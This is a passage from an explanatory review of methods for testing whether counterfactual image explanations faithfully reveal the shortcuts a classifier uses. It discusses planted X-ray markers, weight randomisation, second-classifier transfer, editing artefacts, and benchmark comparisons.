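Fathi's group used the same classifier to guide the same diffusion model twice, first alone and then with a dot detector that discouraged changes to the dot. Without the detector, the average change in the dot score was 0.74, and 90% of the pictures flipped the classifier's prediction. With it, the average change was only 0.06, and every picture flipped the prediction.

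Fathi and colleagues regard the pictures that leave the dot alone as more accurate, but these pictures, like PRISM's, hide the classifier's shortcut. If a picture removed an effusion and kept the dot, the classifier should still output "effusion" about 92% of the time. A flip rate of 100%, instead of about 8%, suggests that the pictures contained something besides an ordinary change in the disease. They may have exaggerated the signs of health or disease, or included adversarial changes. Fathi and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes minor changes throughout the image.

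The pictures did contain some information about the disease. When the researchers added 200 of them to the classifier's training data, its accuracy on healthy X-rays with a dot rose from 8% to 53.1%, and on effusions without a dot from 2.2% to 12.1%. Pictures made without the detector raised the first figure to only 16.6% and lowered the second to 0%.

The usual terms can obscure which explanation is faithful. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call a counterfactual "true" if it changes a causal feature and "false" if it changes something else, which may reveal a shortcut. For Fathi's classifier, the faithful explanation is a "false" counterfactual that removes the dot.

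### Randomising the classifier's weights

Another check replaces the trained classifier with one that has learned nothing. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced it for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where they replaced a network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. A map that barely changes cannot be showing what the network learned.

Cohen's and Väth's groups used the same reasoning to test counterfactual images. Latent Shift passed, but the cone method still drew features of the target class when it was explaining a random network.

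Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that produces adversarial changes would also pass. Such changes depend closely on the classifier's exact weights, so they would disappear after randomisation.

The test can also miss errors that come from the generator. In the invented example, the generator adds squares for the classifier that ignores them because it adds them along with the fluid that classifier responds to. A random network has not learned to respond to fluid, so the generator might add neither fluid nor squares. The researcher would then see squares with the trained classifier and none with the random one, and wrongly conclude that the trained classifier uses squares. Comparing the trained classifier with one that has learned the disease but not the shortcut avoids this mistake.

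### Does the flip carry over to another classifier?

To estimate how many flips are adversarial, Bender and colleagues, in their October 2026 work on foundation models, use a second classifier trained to imitate the first, as Bender and Morik did. The *non-adversarial rate* is

number of pictures that flip both classifiers / number that flip the original classifier

Suppose 80 of 100 pictures flip the original classifier and 60 of those also flip the imitation. The non-adversarial rate is 60/80, or 75%. Bender's group also reports the share of all original images for which the picture flips both classifiers, here 60%, because a method that rarely flips the original classifier can still have a fairly high non-adversarial rate. ACE, a method that turns adversarial attacks into visible edits, had a non-adversarial rate of 58.4% on one synthetic dataset but flipped both classifiers for only 1.2%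 of the original images.

The second classifier needs to imitate the first, including its shortcuts. If Fathi's group had used a second classifier trained on X-rays without dots, removing the dot would probably not have changed its prediction, and the test would have rejected the right explanation as adversarial.

Bender's group acknowledges that some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. These patterns would pass the test. The imaginary hospital's picture with needless fluid would also pass, because both classifiers would respond to the grain that came with it. The test can identify flips peculiar to one network, but it cannot show which visible change caused the others.

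### Changes caused by the editing software

A model may also react to traces that the editing software leaves in an image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for this in its tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. An image editor removed an object from each of 500 everyday photographs. For the control, it processed the same photographs with an instruction to preserve their content. The table shows how often one model's answer changed.

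| | Content preserved | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers, then explains | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Model reasons, then answers | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removing the object changed more answers than the control did, by 5.8 percentage points in both conditions. But the control still changed 38% as many answers as removal when the model answered first, and 58% as many when it reasoned first. Without the control, a researcher might have attributed all the changed answers to the missing objects.

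The control works for averages, but it cannot show whether a particular answer changed because of the object. It may also underestimate the editor's effect, because removing an object means painting in a new background, which could leave more traces than preserving the image.

Another safeguard is to check where the edit occurred. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) keeps an edited photograph only if the edit changed more than 10% of the pixels in the target region and fewer than 30% of the pixels outside it. For a medical scan, 30% would be lenient, because a change that large could include another organ. The check also works only for local features. Scanner grain, for example, covers the whole image, so a correct edit to it would fail.

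Ding and colleagues treat a failed test as evidence that an explanation is inconsistent with the model's behaviour, but a passed test as showing only that no inconsistency was found. Passing a test with a planted shortcut is similarly limited evidence, since a method that finds a planted dot could still miss everything else the classifier uses.

### Do results on planted markers carry over to disease?

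The main objection to these tests is that a planted marker is too easy. The black dot always has the same size and position, and Kumar's detector recognised it perfectly. An early effusion, by contrast, may only slightly blunt an angle whose shape already varies between patients. A generator that can erase the dot may be unable to redraw that angle, and a search may find a strong shortcut but miss a weak sign.

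Fathi's experiment with medical devices provides some reassurance that the method changes a marker less when the classifier relies on it less. Its classifier relied mostly on the disease. A device raised the share of X-rays labelled "effusion" by 2 to 18 percentage points, while an actual effusion raised it by 62 to 78. Without the detector, the counterfactual images changed the device score by 0.20, compared with 0.74 for the dot. But devices vary in size and shape and may be harder for the diffusion model to erase, which would also make the change smaller.

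Bender's group compared the same methods more directly, on an easy shortcut and a harder one. In the Square dataset, the classifier should judge the brightness of a square, but the brightness of the background nearly always matches it. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the classifier should recognise tumours, but the researchers chose training images in which the hospital always predicted the label.

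One of their measures, *unbiasedness*, tests whether the pictures change the feature that the classifier uses most. Suppose the classifier follows the background in 90% of images where the background and square disagree. The pictures then get the ideal score of 100 if the background changes at least as much as the square in 90% of them, and a score of 50 if it does so in only 45%.

Another measure, *gain*, tests whether the pictures help to repair the classifier. An unbiased classifier selects the pictures in which only the shortcut changed. These go into the training data with their original label, since the disease has not changed. Gain is the percentage of the classifier's error that retraining removes, so raising accuracy from 60% to 80% is a gain of 50.

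| Method | Unbiasedness, Square | Unbiasedness, Camelyon17 | Gain, Square | Gain, Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder | 0 | 88.1 | 0 | 12.5 |
| DiME, which FastDiME speeds up | 31.6 | 43.6 | 69.1 | −3.9 |
| ACE | 0 | 93.9 | 38.8 | 7.4 |
| FastDiME | 55.3 | 42.2 | 66.3 | 15.3 |
| SCE, the group's earlier method | 81.5 | 76.4 | 90.6 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE, its new method | 96.5 | 56.8 | 77.0 | 35.0 |

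The two methods with the lowest unbiasedness on Square have the highest on Camelyon17. DiDAE, the best on Square, falls from 96.5 to 56.8. Every method with a gain on Square had a much smaller one on the tissue images. Performance on the easy shortcut was a poor guide to performance on the harder one, which supports the objection.

The exact ranking is less certain. The diffusion autoencoder flipped no images on Square, so its score there is automatically 0. Some scores varied greatly between runs, and the Camelyon17 results for DiME, ACE and SCE come from a single run each. The lower gains could also mean that the classifier was harder to repair, even where the pictures correctly showed the shortcut.

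DiDAE has also found a shortcut that nobody planted. Bender's group first tested it on photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, after arranging the training data so that water jets indicated fireboats. Given a public list of 6,144 visual features, the method ranked the water jet first. The group then applied it to an ordinary classifier of freight and passenger railway cars, and the ranking pointed to a view along the tracks. Retraining with pictures of this feature raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is some evidence that the tracks mattered, but the classifier had misclassified only 2 of the 45 test photographs with tracks before retraining. Many of the edits also redrew the whole scene, not just the tracks.

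None of these shortcuts is a subtle sign of disease. A more realistic test would add such a sign to healthy X-rays, using a fixed formula to slightly blunt the angle at the lung base in a randomly chosen half. A classifier trained to separate the two halves could succeed only by using the blunting or traces of the editing. Giving the other half an equally large edit that preserved the angle would make those traces less useful to the classifier. Researchers could then make the blunting fainter in steps and record when each explanation method stopped showing it.
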